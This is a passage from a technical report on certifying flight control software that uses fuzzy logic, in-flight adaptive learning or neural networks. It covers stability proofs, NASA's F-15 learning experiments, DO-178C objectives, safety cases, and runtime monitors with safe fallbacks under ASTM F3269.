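Finding V can be difficult. Arnett and colleagues guessed a function for the pendulum from its energy, and simulations over a range of states suggested that the function never increased. Z3 found exceptions in 8 of the 36 regions. The controller could still have been stable, because another function might have worked, and 5,000 further simulations in those regions suggested that it was. The team called the result inconclusive.

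It had the same problem with the linear controller that it used for comparison, and there the cause is clearly the choice of function. That controller gives the pendulum an angular acceleration of 14.715 sin θ − 339θ − 22.8ω, where θ is the angle and ω is the speed of rotation. With

V = ω²/2 + 169.5θ² − 14.715(1 − cos θ),

most terms cancel, and V changes at the rate −22.8ω², which is never positive. The linear controller is therefore stable. A similar function may well exist for the fuzzy controller, because its rules also push back harder the faster the pendulum falls, but the team did not find one.

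Takagi–Sugeno controllers make the search more systematic. The output of each rule is a formula instead of a fixed number. One rule might be "if the airspeed is low, then the deflection is 20 times the error", and another might use 5 times the error at high airspeed. This resembles gain scheduling, a conventional method of changing a flight control system's settings with speed and altitude. The engineer describes the aircraft as a blend of linear models and looks for a single V that decreases for each combination of model and rule that can occur. V then decreases for every blend too, because its rate of change is a weighted average of negative numbers. Proving each combination stable with its own V is not enough, since a system that keeps moving between two stable modes can still be unstable.

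A single Lyapunov function may not exist even if the system is stable. Some researchers therefore use a different function in each region, but they have to show that the jumps between functions at the boundaries don't invalidate the stability proof. *Stability analysis of switched fuzzy systems via model checking* avoids Lyapunov functions because they are hard to find, and instead calculates which states a simplified version of the system can reach.

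The need for a model conflicts with one of the main attractions of fuzzy control, which is that it can be used without one. In *Model-less Fuzzy Logic Control*, Benjamin (2018) sought a controller for a NASA programme, one that could fly an aircraft whose mathematical model is unknown. Noel Duerksen of Raytheon Aircraft had a similar aim in 1996, when he used the same pair of fuzzy controllers, for throttle and elevator, to fly simulations of a single-engine piston aeroplane and a business jet. A designer who uses fuzzy control because there is no good model has no basis for a proof of stability, so somebody would have to produce a model for certification.

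### Rules that an algorithm has tuned

Engineers can let data or simulated trials set the membership functions and rules. A neuro-fuzzy system adjusts them with neural-network training methods. A genetic fuzzy system tries out a population of candidates, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to produce the next generation. *Development of a Genetic Fuzzy Controller for an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, for example, describes a drone autopilot whose rules and membership functions both evolve in simulated flight.

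This brings back the traceability problem. A reviewer can still read each rule, but no engineer chose it, and its only justification is that the candidate containing it scored well. This is still better than with a neural network, because the reviewer can disagree with the rule and change it.

In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) tried this at Thales Avionics, which sells the software they used. They evolved a fuzzy tree to control a small force of soldiers, a medical aircraft and a tank in the video game StarCraft 2. After 9,000 simulated battles, they checked the best tree against four requirements.

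| Requirement | After evolution | After manual correction |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy soldier who is not under attack has very low priority for healing | Violated | Proved |
| If another soldier is already attacking a nearly dead enemy, further shots at it have very low priority | Proved | No correction needed |
| If a shot would hit a weakened friendly soldier, the tank fires only if it would do very high damage to the enemy | Violated | Proved |
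| The tank never fires if the shot would hit a friendly soldier | Violated | Proved, but the force lost its test battle |

The first violation shows the benefit of readable rules. The tool found a healing priority of 0.3, but the requirement was a value below 0.25. The team traced this to one rule whose output was "low", changed that output to "very low" and proved that the requirement was met. With a neural network, the developers would have had to retrain it and hope that nothing else changed.

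The tree had 150 rules, while a single fuzzy system with the same inputs and sets would have needed 39,062,500. The team warns that fuzzy logic does not make a system explainable unless someone designs it to be. The proofs cover the controller's outputs but not how a battle unfolds, and results from a game are weak evidence about an aircraft.

An earlier experiment by members of the same team was closer to aviation. An evolved fuzzy tree steered a simulated drone along a corridor using five distance sensors. The controller had four requirements, one of which was that the drone should turn away from a wall less than 50 metres to its side. Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022) reports that the controller flew the corridor successfully in many scenarios, but formal verification showed that it violated several of these requirements. In both experiments,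 the controllers performed well in simulation but had violations that only the proof tools revealed.

Tuning can also make the intermediate values of a fuzzy tree meaningless. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) measured this in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, using a system that predicts how many flights a jet engine has left. The system uses the average readings of 13 sensors during cruise to estimate the health of each component, then the damage, and finally the remaining life. The tree has 411 rules, compared with 1,594,323 for a single system with three fuzzy sets per sensor.

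The team fitted the health estimates to their true values in simulated data and then froze them so that later tuning could not change their meaning. When it tuned the next layer, component damage, only to predict remaining life, the typical error on one group of engines fell from 8.1 to 6.8 flights, but the damage values no longer described the components. A developer who tunes the whole tree for accuracy alone may therefore end up with rules in which the value labelled "compressor damage" does not measure compressor damage.

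Even with the meaning protected, the fitted numbers are hard to justify. One rule turns a high temperature, a low pressure and a medium pressure into a compressor efficiency change of −0.00186. A reviewer can read this rule but cannot tell from first principles why the value should be −0.00186 rather than −0.0025.

Henry and colleagues list properties that a tool could prove, such as that predicted life never rises when estimated damage does, but they did not run such a tool. The design guarantees that the prediction is zero once estimated damage reaches its maximum. This guarantee was of little use for engines in which only the fan was failing, because the sensors did not reveal the fan's condition. Estimated damage rose only part of the way to its maximum as these engines approached failure, and the typical error was about 20 flights instead of the usual 10 to 13.

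### What has flown

Documented uses of fuzzy logic in aviation are few, and most have little to do with flight controls. Henry and colleagues cite a system, described in 2008, that checked an airline's CFM56 engines for faults with fuzzy rules written by experts, using one set of cruise readings per flight. Authorities give credit for this kind of maintenance monitoring only in tasks that do not affect safety. Eureka Magazine's *Using fuzzy logic to teach drones to land on moving targets* reports laboratory experiments at the University of Cincinnati in which quadcopters with evolved fuzzy controllers land on moving robots. Alpha, a genetic fuzzy system from 2016, defeated 12 human pilots in simulated air combat.

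There appears to be no public record of a fuzzy controller being approved for the flight controls of a civil aircraft. This is weak evidence that authorities have refused any, because a manufacturer that got a small fuzzy controller approved as ordinary software would have no reason to announce that its lookup table was fuzzy.

### Fuzzy logic in current guidance

European and American guidance on AI concentrates on machine learning. EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA intends to extend the proposal later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based technologies and hybrids. Meanwhile, EASA has included reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works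 from explicit knowledge, in Proposed Issue 03, a draft of its next concept paper.

Fuzzy logic's place in these categories has to be inferred. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft, EASA distinguishes knowledge-based AI, whose reasoning engine draws its own conclusions, from traditional programs, whose rules are all hand-written and traceable. A fixed fuzzy controller with hand-written rules fits the second description better, which would leave it under DO-178C. Some engineers might object that blending rules is a form of reasoning, so an applicant would need to settle the classification with the authority early.

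The American papers leave a similar gap. Neogi includes fuzzy logic in AI, but her questions about what evidence is sufficient all concern machine learning. The FAA divides AI into learned and learning, and rules written by a person don't obviously fit either category.

AIR6987, a classification of AI techniques published by the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, focuses on supervised learning and explicitly gives no guidance. The committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, deals with gaps that arise when training produces the design. A hand-written rule table does not have those gaps, so the draft would be relevant to a fuzzy controller only if it had been tuned with data.

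Tuned controllers are harder to certify. EASA's 2025 proposal would probably apply to a controller fitted to labelled examples, because it is data-driven. Most of the drone controllers, however, evolved through simulated flights. This kind of learning by trial and reward is closest to reinforcement learning, which the proposal leaves for later.

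## Controllers that go on learning in flight

A controller with fixed settings can handle only the situations that its designers or its training data anticipated, and damage is hard to anticipate. If an aileron stops working, an aircraft may still be controllable with its other surfaces and its engines, but the pilot or the controller has to find the right combination within seconds. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth gives the example of a B-1A bomber lost in 1984. Its wing sweep changed without a matching transfer of fuel, which made the aircraft less stable than its control system could handle.

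An adaptive controller changes its own settings in flight according to how the aircraft responds. Gain scheduling is not adaptive in this sense, because it only selects from settings that engineers worked out beforehand. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), an FAA-published study by NASA Langley and Honeywell, found that no commercial aircraft had used adaptive controllers, although Boeing was using adaptive control in a guided bomb.

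### One adaptive loop

Suppose a pilot asks for a roll rate of 10 degrees per second. The controller multiplies the request by a weight w, which starts at 1, and a healthy aircraft rolls at the commanded rate. Damage then halves the aircraft's response.

1. **Reference model.** This is a formula for how the aircraft should respond. Here it simply gives the requested rate, 10.
2. **Tracking error.** The sensor measures a roll rate of 5, so the error e is 10 − 5 = 5.
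3. **Weight update.** The controller adds g × e × r to the weight, where r is the request and g is the learning rate. With g = 0.005, the weight rises from 1 to 1.25.
4. **Corrected command.** The controller now commands 12.5, and the aircraft rolls at 6.25.

Each repetition removes a quarter of the remaining error, and the weight approaches 2, the value that exactly compensates for the damage. The controller does this without information about what broke. Engineers call this direct adaptation. In indirect adaptation, the software first estimates how the aircraft now behaves, then calculates new settings from that estimate.

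A learning rate that works well in gentle flying can be unstable when the pilot manoeuvres hard, as a pilot with a damaged aircraft may have to. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − g × b × r², where g is the learning rate, b is the fraction of the normal response that remains, and r is the size of the pilot's request. If g × b is 0.0025, a request of 10 multiplies the error by 0.75, so the error shrinks. A request of 30 multiplies it by −1.25, so each correction overshoots and the error grows.

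### What approval of a fixed version leaves out

When a controller updates its weights in flight, earlier tests no longer cover it, and testing every possible version in advance is impractical. The pitch network in NASA's F-15 experiments had seven weights, and trying only ten values of each would mean testing 10 million controllers.

Two aircraft of the same type can also come to behave differently. Designers usually add a dead zone, a range of small errors from which the controller does not learn, so that it doesn't adapt to noise. Suppose the dead zone is 2 degrees per second and two aircraft suffer the same damage. One pilot asks for a roll rate of 10 degrees per second, and the controller stops learning after four updates, with its weight at 1.68. The other pilot flies gently and asks for only 3 degrees per second. The error is 1.5, which is inside the dead zone, so the weight stays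 at 1. If both pilots then ask for 10 degrees per second, the first aircraft rolls at 8.4 and the second at 5.

A faulty sensor can cause the controller to learn the wrong weight. If the sensor on a healthy aircraft reports half the true roll rate, its readings match those from the damaged aircraft, and the controller learns the same weight of 1.68. The aircraft then rolls at 16.8 degrees per second when the pilot asks for 10.

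The result of learning can also depend on the starting point. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues describe an algorithm that always changes its settings in the direction that reduces the error. It can get stuck at settings that are better than nearby ones but far from the best. Starting from the same settings every time would make the result more repeatable, but they consider this unrealistic because the system may have to restart in mid-flight.

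### The F-15 experiments

NASA tested neural flight control on a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing. The first network, flown in 1999, was pre-trained and did not learn in flight. It replaced large tables of aerodynamic data that the controller used to calculate its commands. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that the team had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed the mismatch until the flights were over, although the aircraft had handled poorly in pitch.

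When the programme resumed, the team kept the faulty network to find out whether a learning system could correct it. In 2003, an estimation algorithm and a second network calculated corrections in flight, but the aircraft recorded them without using them. The correction was more than 50 per cent for the value that describes how the nose responds to a change in angle of attack. Two test manoeuvres gave almost the same figure, 0.0025 and 0.0024. Another correction was less reliable, at −0.0012 in one manoeuvre and −0.0006 in the other. In simulation, the corrections improved the aircraft's predicted handling.

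In 2006, the learning affected the controls for the first time. Three networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, adjusted the commands of a more conventional controller, and their weights changed in flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe the limits on the experiment:

| Limit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Dead zones | The networks ignored small errors; the thresholds were 20 per cent above the errors of a healthy aircraft in simulation |
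| Weight limits | No weight could grow beyond a set size |
| Floating limiter | The networks' commands could drift slowly over a wide range, but a large, fast change met a limit and could switch the system off |
| Flight conditions | Subsonic flight between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, in manoeuvres with predicted loads of at most 70 per cent of the design limit |

The team simulated two kinds of failure. One changed the movement of the canards to make the aircraft less stable, and the other locked the left stabilator, a tail surface that helps control pitch and roll.

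Bosworth found that learning raised the stability margin in a severe canard failure from about 18 per cent to 44 per cent. The margin here is the amount by which the strength of the control response could fall before the aircraft became unstable. But the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its limit. The margins are also approximate. The calculation applies to a fixed controller, so Bosworth had to hold the weights at their average values, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary.

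With the locked stabilator, learning made matters worse on average. Pilots rated how precisely they could hold formation on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, compare the results with those of a later, revised version:

| Stabilator locked in its normal position | No learning | 2006 version | Revised version |
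|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot rating | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Largest roll-rate error in a banking manoeuvre, degrees per second | About 14 | About the same or worse | 7 |

These averages rest on very few ratings. The 5 appears to come from two, a 3 from one pilot and a 7 from the other, and Burken and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive rating would need more data. The first pilot noticed that the aircraft improved considerably after about 30 seconds of learning. That delay is acceptable in a test at 20,000 feet but could be too long after damage near the ground.

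### How learning fed an oscillation

The 2006 version was prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's movements and make them larger. Burken and colleagues traced the problem largely to one of the networks' inputs, which the conventional part of the controller calculated from the same tracking error that drove the learning.

In the simple loop above, the weight changes by g × e × r. If the input r is proportional to the error, say 3e, the change becomes 3g × e². A square is never negative, so an error of +2 and an error of −2 both increase the weight. The weight therefore keeps growing during an oscillation, even though the error alternates in sign. The controller reacts more and more strongly, which enlarges the oscillation and speeds up the learning. A delay of about 0.05 seconds between the networks and the flight computer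 made this worse.

For the revised version, the team removed this input, simplified the dead zones and made the weights decay slightly at every step unless new errors maintained them. It also reduced the learning rate during aggressive manoeuvres. In the simple loop, this means replacing g with

g / (1 + R × r²),

where R is a constant. With R = 0.01, a request of 30 lowers the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0005, and each update multiplies the error by 0.775 instead of −1.25. With half the normal response, an update can never remove more than a quarter of the error, however large the request, so the learning no longer overshoots.

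The revision worked for the failure that exposed the problem, but other failures may reveal new ones. Bomben and colleagues noted that the 2006 system needed extensive tuning, much of it in a piloted simulator, and that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The simulator also predicted more severe effects from the canard failures than the pilots found in flight.

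### Stability proofs and confidence measures

Engineers can use Lyapunov's method to prove that learning is stable. In the simple loop with half the normal response, the ideal weight is 2, so let V = (w − 2)². Each update multiplies V by (1 − g × b × r²)². For a request of 10, this factor is about 0.56, so V shrinks and the weight approaches 2. If the pilot requests nothing, r is 0 and V stays the same. With a suitable learning rate, V never increases. This guarantees that the weight stays bounded, but not that it reaches the ideal value.

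The F-15 system also had a proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded, but the aircraft was still prone to oscillation. A bounded oscillation can still make precise flying impossible. To be useful for certification, a proof would have to limit the size of the error and how long it lasts, with realistic delays and sensor noise. Jacklin and colleagues found no general method that guarantees learning within a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues consider L1 adaptive control promising because it separates the speed of learning from the stability of the control loop, and it comes with guarantees for both. NASA has flown it on an unmanned scale model of an airliner.

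A confidence measure estimates how much to rely on what the system has learned. Suppose the roll-rate sensor has a typical error of 1 degree per second. If the pilot asks for 10 degrees per second and the aircraft rolls at 5, the estimated response is 0.5 of the commanded rate, give or take 0.1. If the pilot asks for only 1 degree per second, the uncertainty is ten times as large, and the controller should not learn from the result. The F-15 system of 2003 applied this idea by testing the variance of each estimate, the amount of information in the data and whether the result persisted. The network learned only from estimates that passed.

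A measure of confidence in the learned weights protects against noise but not against a consistent fault. A sensor that always reports half the true roll rate gives steady, plausible readings, so confidence in the wrong weight would be high. Detecting that fault requires a second sensor or another independent source.

### DO-178C, objective by objective

Wilkinson and colleagues investigated which objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C an adaptive controller could meet. Because adaptive systems vary so much, they chose one example, a flight controller that calculates new settings using a model of the expected response. It applies them only after a trigger, such as a failure or a command from the pilot.

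| Objectives | Difficulty for the adaptive controller |
|---|---|
| Write high-level and low-level requirements | The behaviour depends on what the controller has learned, and stability can get lost when developers divide system requirements into smaller ones |
| Trace requirements to code | The links cannot easily show that the requirements cover all learned behaviour, or that there is no unintended function |
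| Check accuracy and fit with the flight computer | The longest execution time and largest memory use are harder to determine |
| Test normal and abnormal inputs | Nobody can test every input with every learned state, and the correct result is hard to predict |
| Measure structural coverage | Full coverage of the code does not show that the tests covered the learned states |
| Follow coding standards, separate programs on a shared computer, explain unexpected test results | Possibly no harder than usual |

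The study's table is incomplete because the team ran out of resources before reaching a verdict on some objectives, including the one on how parts of the program pass data and control to each other.

It proposed doing more of the work before software development begins. Engineers would prove that the learning is stable and settles quickly enough, and would set an allowed range for every learned value. They would also show that the controller takes over only when appropriate, that switching it on or off doesn't jolt the aircraft, and that it doesn't learn from noise. These properties would become ordinary requirements, which software developers could verify with formal methods and simulation as well as tests. The team considered testing "insuperable unless guided by analysis".

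Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that this needs no major change to the regulations. They may be right about the rules, but the method has gaps. To make verification manageable, engineers need a way to group learned states that behave alike and a way to measure how many of the states they have covered. They reported that neither technique was known. A triggered controller is easier to justify than one that is always active, because it cannot affect a healthy aircraft unless the trigger fails. After a failure, though, there may be no safe controller to switch back to, which is one reason for wanting adaptation.

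### A safety case for learning

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues at the University of York (2007) point out that a developer could verify the program that runs a learning network to the highest software level and still not know what the aircraft will do, because that depends on what the network learns. They therefore want safety cases to rely mainly on evidence about the controller's behaviour, supported by evidence about the development process.

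One safety argument for adaptive controllers divides an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. In one version, the developer argues that the adaptive controller is at least as safe as a conventional one. The developer has to show that it behaves practically the same wherever the conventional controller is safe, and that it is also safe in some situations where the conventional one is not. Engineers can check the first part by running both controllers on the same inputs, but they need simulations of possible damage to check the second. In the other version, the developer argues that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable and that only adaptation can provide the benefit.

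The F-15 system of 2006 would have failed under the first argument. It did not harm the handling of the healthy aircraft. With a locked stabilator, pilots could manage the aircraft with learning turned off, but one pilot found the handling clearly worse with it turned on. The revised version did better in the same situation.

The comparison must also account for how rarely learning helps. Suppose learning would save one aircraft every billion flight hours but cause the loss of a healthy one every 100 million. It would cause ten accidents for each one it prevented. Proving that the rate of accidents caused by learning is low enough is as hard as it is for any other critical function.

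The York team was less optimistic than Wilkinson and colleagues about formal methods. It doubted that engineers could mathematically model an adaptive system and its surroundings accurately enough, and it preferred safety monitors and direct evidence of behaviour. The F-15 results give some support to this caution, since the oscillations occurred despite the stability proof. But the two approaches are compatible, because a safety case can include proofs, flight tests and simulations.

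### Fleet updates instead of learning in flight

Regulators currently have no established method for certifying a controller that learns in flight, though they have not permanently banned such controllers. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats learning systems as "ongoing research topics" and mentions that they may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification. EASA's W-shaped process requires developers to freeze a network before installing it.

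Instead of letting the network learn in flight, the manufacturer can collect data from aircraft in service, retrain the network on the ground and distribute a new frozen version. The FAA expects developers to show that each version is safe before they release it, which limits how often they can update the network. It therefore wants assurance methods that keep the work proportionate to the update.

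Releasing tested updates largely addresses FAST's concern that later operators may not receive what a system has learned. An update can include experience from every airline, and a buyer of a used aircraft can check which version it has. Aircraft may still differ while an update is being installed. If a manufacturer updates 20 aircraft a week, a fleet of 1,000 takes almost a year, but during that time the fleet has only two versions, both tested, rather than a different untested version on each aircraft. Retraining can introduce new errors, so developers have to repeat the old tests and add new ones for each version.

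Fleet updates cannot help an aircraft that has just lost part of its wing. But to handle that damage, the controller only has to learn for the rest of the flight. Mechanics could reset the weights to their approved values after repairing the aircraft, so no learned changes would pass to the next operator. FAST's concern applies to systems that keep what they learn from one flight to the next. The learning network in the F-15 experiments of 2003 could have become such a system, because NASA chose it partly for its long-term memory.

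## Monitors and safe fallbacks around an unproven component

NASA could let learning networks control its F-15 in 2006 partly because a limiter could switch them off. The limiter acted as a runtime monitor, a separate, conventionally assured component that checks another component in operation and can override or disable it. Runtime assurance means relying on such a monitor and a safe fallback instead of proving in advance that the monitored component always behaves well. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering, traces this approach to the Simplex architecture, which computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001.

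### From proposal to handover

Suppose a neural network flies a drone over hills, and the drone must always stay at least 150 metres above the ground. The system repeats these steps several times a second:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data, for example by discarding impossible values and comparing sensors with each other.
3. The safety monitor calculates whether the drone could still recover in time if the network stayed in control.
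4. If it could, a switch passes the network's command to the controls. If not, the switch hands over to a recovery function, here a simple autopilot that climbs.
5. When the drone is well clear of the ground, the monitor may return control to the network.

The monitor has to act well before the drone reaches 150 metres. If the drone descends at speed v, the handover takes time t and the recovery slows the descent at rate a, the drone loses a height of

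v × t + v² / (2a).

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of one second and a recovery acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 20 + 40 = 60 metres, so the monitor has to act at 210 metres. At 40 metres per second, the drone needs 200 metres, so the monitor has to act at 350 metres.

The monitor also has to allow for the worst command the network could give during the delay. If the network pushes the nose down and the descent speeds up from 20 to 25 metres per second, the drone loses 85 metres instead of 60. If the monitor acted at 210 metres, the drone would sink to 125 metres.

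This calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so it would also suit a fuzzy controller or one that learns in flight. Some designs replace the abrupt switch with a filter that changes each command only as much as safety requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this idea to the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet. Its filter uses control barrier functions, which limit how quickly an aircraft may approach the edge of its safe region.

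### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standard for this pattern is ASTM International's F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to crewed ones. ASTM calls anything that has not gone through accepted design assurance a "complex function", and its examples include machine learning and fuzzy logic.

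| What the designer has to do | Why |
|---|---|
| Set the limits of safe operation, and an earlier threshold at which the monitor acts | Recovery takes time and space |
| Develop the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function to the level that the safety assessment requires | Safety now depends on these parts |
| Measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery | A late handover may be useless |
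| Prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands | The switch itself could upset the aircraft |
| Detect and handle failures of the assured parts | A monitor that has failed silently protects nobody |
| Use the system only where both the monitor and a recovery function work | Elsewhere nothing limits the complex function |

The last requirement is the most restrictive. If the drone's terrain map covers only the Alps and its recovery climb works only above a certain speed, the network may fly the drone only over the Alps and above that speed.

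ASTM also recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth. In the drone, the monitor could take over at 210 metres but return control only at 260. Designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

In ASTM's main example, the complex function is a human pilot. An automatic system on US Air Force F-16s takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. The system doesn't need a model of why the pilot failed to react, just as the drone's monitor doesn't need a model of the network.

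An applicant still needs the authority's agreement to use the standard, even though an FAA employee helped write a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the thinking behind its revision. ASTM noted in 2021 that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

### How much safety a monitor adds

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the kind of error, the rate of undetected errors is

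10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

That is low enough for a major failure condition but ten times too high for a hazardous one.

The second factor must be the chance that the monitor misses an error *when the network has made one*. That chance may be far higher than the monitor's average miss rate if, for example, glare on a shared camera causes both to fail. If the monitor always misses 10 per cent of the network's errors, and misses one in 1,000 of the rest, the rate of undetected errors is 10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 10⁻⁴ per hour.

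| Share of network errors that always defeat the monitor | Undetected errors per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 10,000 |

Even a shared weakness of 1 per cent pushes the result slightly above the limit for major failure conditions. *GURU* cites similar experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared causes is a software fault present in every identical copy. The usual defence is to use different designs.

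Testing cannot easily show that a monitor is good enough for a catastrophic failure condition. To bring this network's rate of undetected errors down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor could miss only one error in a million. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to catch about 3 million errors in a row, which would take the same 3 billion hours as testing the whole system directly. Engineers can insert artificial errors instead, but the result then depends on how closely these resemble real ones.

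If the monitor's task is simple, engineers can use a proof instead of estimating how many network errors the monitor misses. For the drone, they can prove that the monitor acts in time whatever the network commands, provided that the terrain map, the sensors and the model of the drone are accurate. They then need to estimate only how often those assumptions fail.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

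With a safety net, developers find a network's errors before the aircraft flies. This suits the collision avoidance networks because developers can compare them with the original table and store the correct advice wherever the two disagree. In flight, a check module searches these stored cases first and runs the network only if it finds no match.

In the first version, from 2021, researchers divided part of the input range of ACAS Xu into 304,000 boxes. A verification tool checked whether the network's possible advice agreed with the table throughout each box, and the safety net stored every box where the tool could not confirm agreement. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues instead checked every grid point of HCAS and VCAS, the simplified horizontal and vertical systems.

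| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total (1 MiB is about 1.05 megabytes) | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit into a current flight management computer. On a desktop processor, each answer took less than 50 millionths of a second, and the system needs only one per second. The team argues that checking every grid point and correcting every error also solves the problem of generalisation bounds, because there is no gap left to estimate. Even with a poor network, the system would give correct advice at those points, because the safety net would store more corrections.

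The memory saving is less impressive than it looks because the team compares its results for HCAS and VCAS with the 4,096 MiB or more needed for a full ACAS X table, a much larger system. A plain list of the correct advice at every grid point, with one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. It would be smaller than either safety net and need no neural network. The team estimates that better packing could reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but storing two pieces of advice in each byte could also shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB. A network might save memory in the full ACAS Xu, which would have around 1.2 billion points in each part, but the team has not built a safety net of that size.

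The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. Between them, the system rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, or roughly one every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift an intruder 10,000 feet away by almost 800 feet to the side. The 2021 version covered whole boxes and did not have this gap, but it was limited to one pair of speeds and one time value. Neither version could work for a vision network, which has no table to compare with.

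### Checking a vision system

A monitor needs a definition of "unsafe" that it can check. It can easily check height above the ground, but it is harder to check whether the network has found the wrong runway. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a monitor can detect a violation only if it has access to the relevant information. A program that could always tell whether the network was right about the runway could probably find the runway itself, although checking an answer can be easier than producing it, especially if the answer has to fit known facts.

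Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, used the known shape of the runway. They adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal:

1. The network marks the four corners of the runway in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each coordinate as a standard deviation.
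2. A program finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the four corners best.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear from there.
4. It divides the remaining differences by the predicted standard deviations, squares them and adds them up.
5. If the sum is too large, it rejects the estimate.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation are described by six numbers, so two independent checks remain. If the predicted uncertainties are correct, the sum exceeds s with probability e^(−s/2). A limit of 9.2 therefore rejects 1 per cent of good estimates, which at 30 images per second means a false alarm about every three seconds. A limit of 27.6 rejects one good estimate in a million, or about one every nine hours, but also accepts larger errors.

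The team trained its networks on images of landing approaches. The network it used to test the monitor had an average error of 0.8 pixels. On 1,261 validation images, the sums closely followed the expected distribution. The team then moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's output, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. The check works for this fault, but the team tested only one large error of one kind.

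Many other errors would pass the check. If all four corners are 20 pixels too far to the right, they look almost exactly as they would from an aircraft pointing slightly further left, so the fit is nearly perfect. A network that picks the wrong one of two identical parallel runways also gives a consistent answer. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect a fault if the errors at all the corners are perfectly correlated.

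The predicted uncertainties also have to be accurate. The network's were slightly too small, and the team suggests raising its standard deviations by about 20 per cent. If real errors are 20 per cent larger than predicted, a limit meant to reject 1 per cent of good estimates rejects about 4 per cent. Larger standard deviations make the sum smaller, so more faults pass. The team is therefore wrong to recommend erring on the side of too much uncertainty to keep the check sensitive.

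A check against independent information can catch some of these errors. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén designed a hypothetical "Smart Eye" that recognises runway lights, markings and surfaces in poor visibility. It compares their positions with an airport database and hides any that do not match. The pilot would see a false reference only if both the network and the database were wrong, so the designers require the two sets of positions to come from different sources. Fog does not affect the database, so the network and database are more plausibly independent than two networks that read the same image. However, databases do contain errors, and Daedalean discovered one on a test flight.

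### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A network's estimate of its own uncertainty is least reliable when conditions differ from those in the training data, which is when a monitor most depends on it. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network may then report high confidence in a badly wrong output. Designers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. A simple detector checks whether measurable conditions, such as the approach angle or image brightness, lie within the operational design domain. A more elaborate one compares the network's internal values with those produced by the training images and raises an alarm if the difference is large.

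Detectors of unfamiliar images are hard to use when such images are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 per cent of these and 1 per cent of ordinary images. In a million images, it raises 95 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones.

The network may also correctly interpret an image with an unfamiliar type of runway light and misinterpret one with a familiar type. The detector can therefore warn that the test results may no longer apply, but it cannot replace a check of the network's answer.

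### False alarms and late handovers

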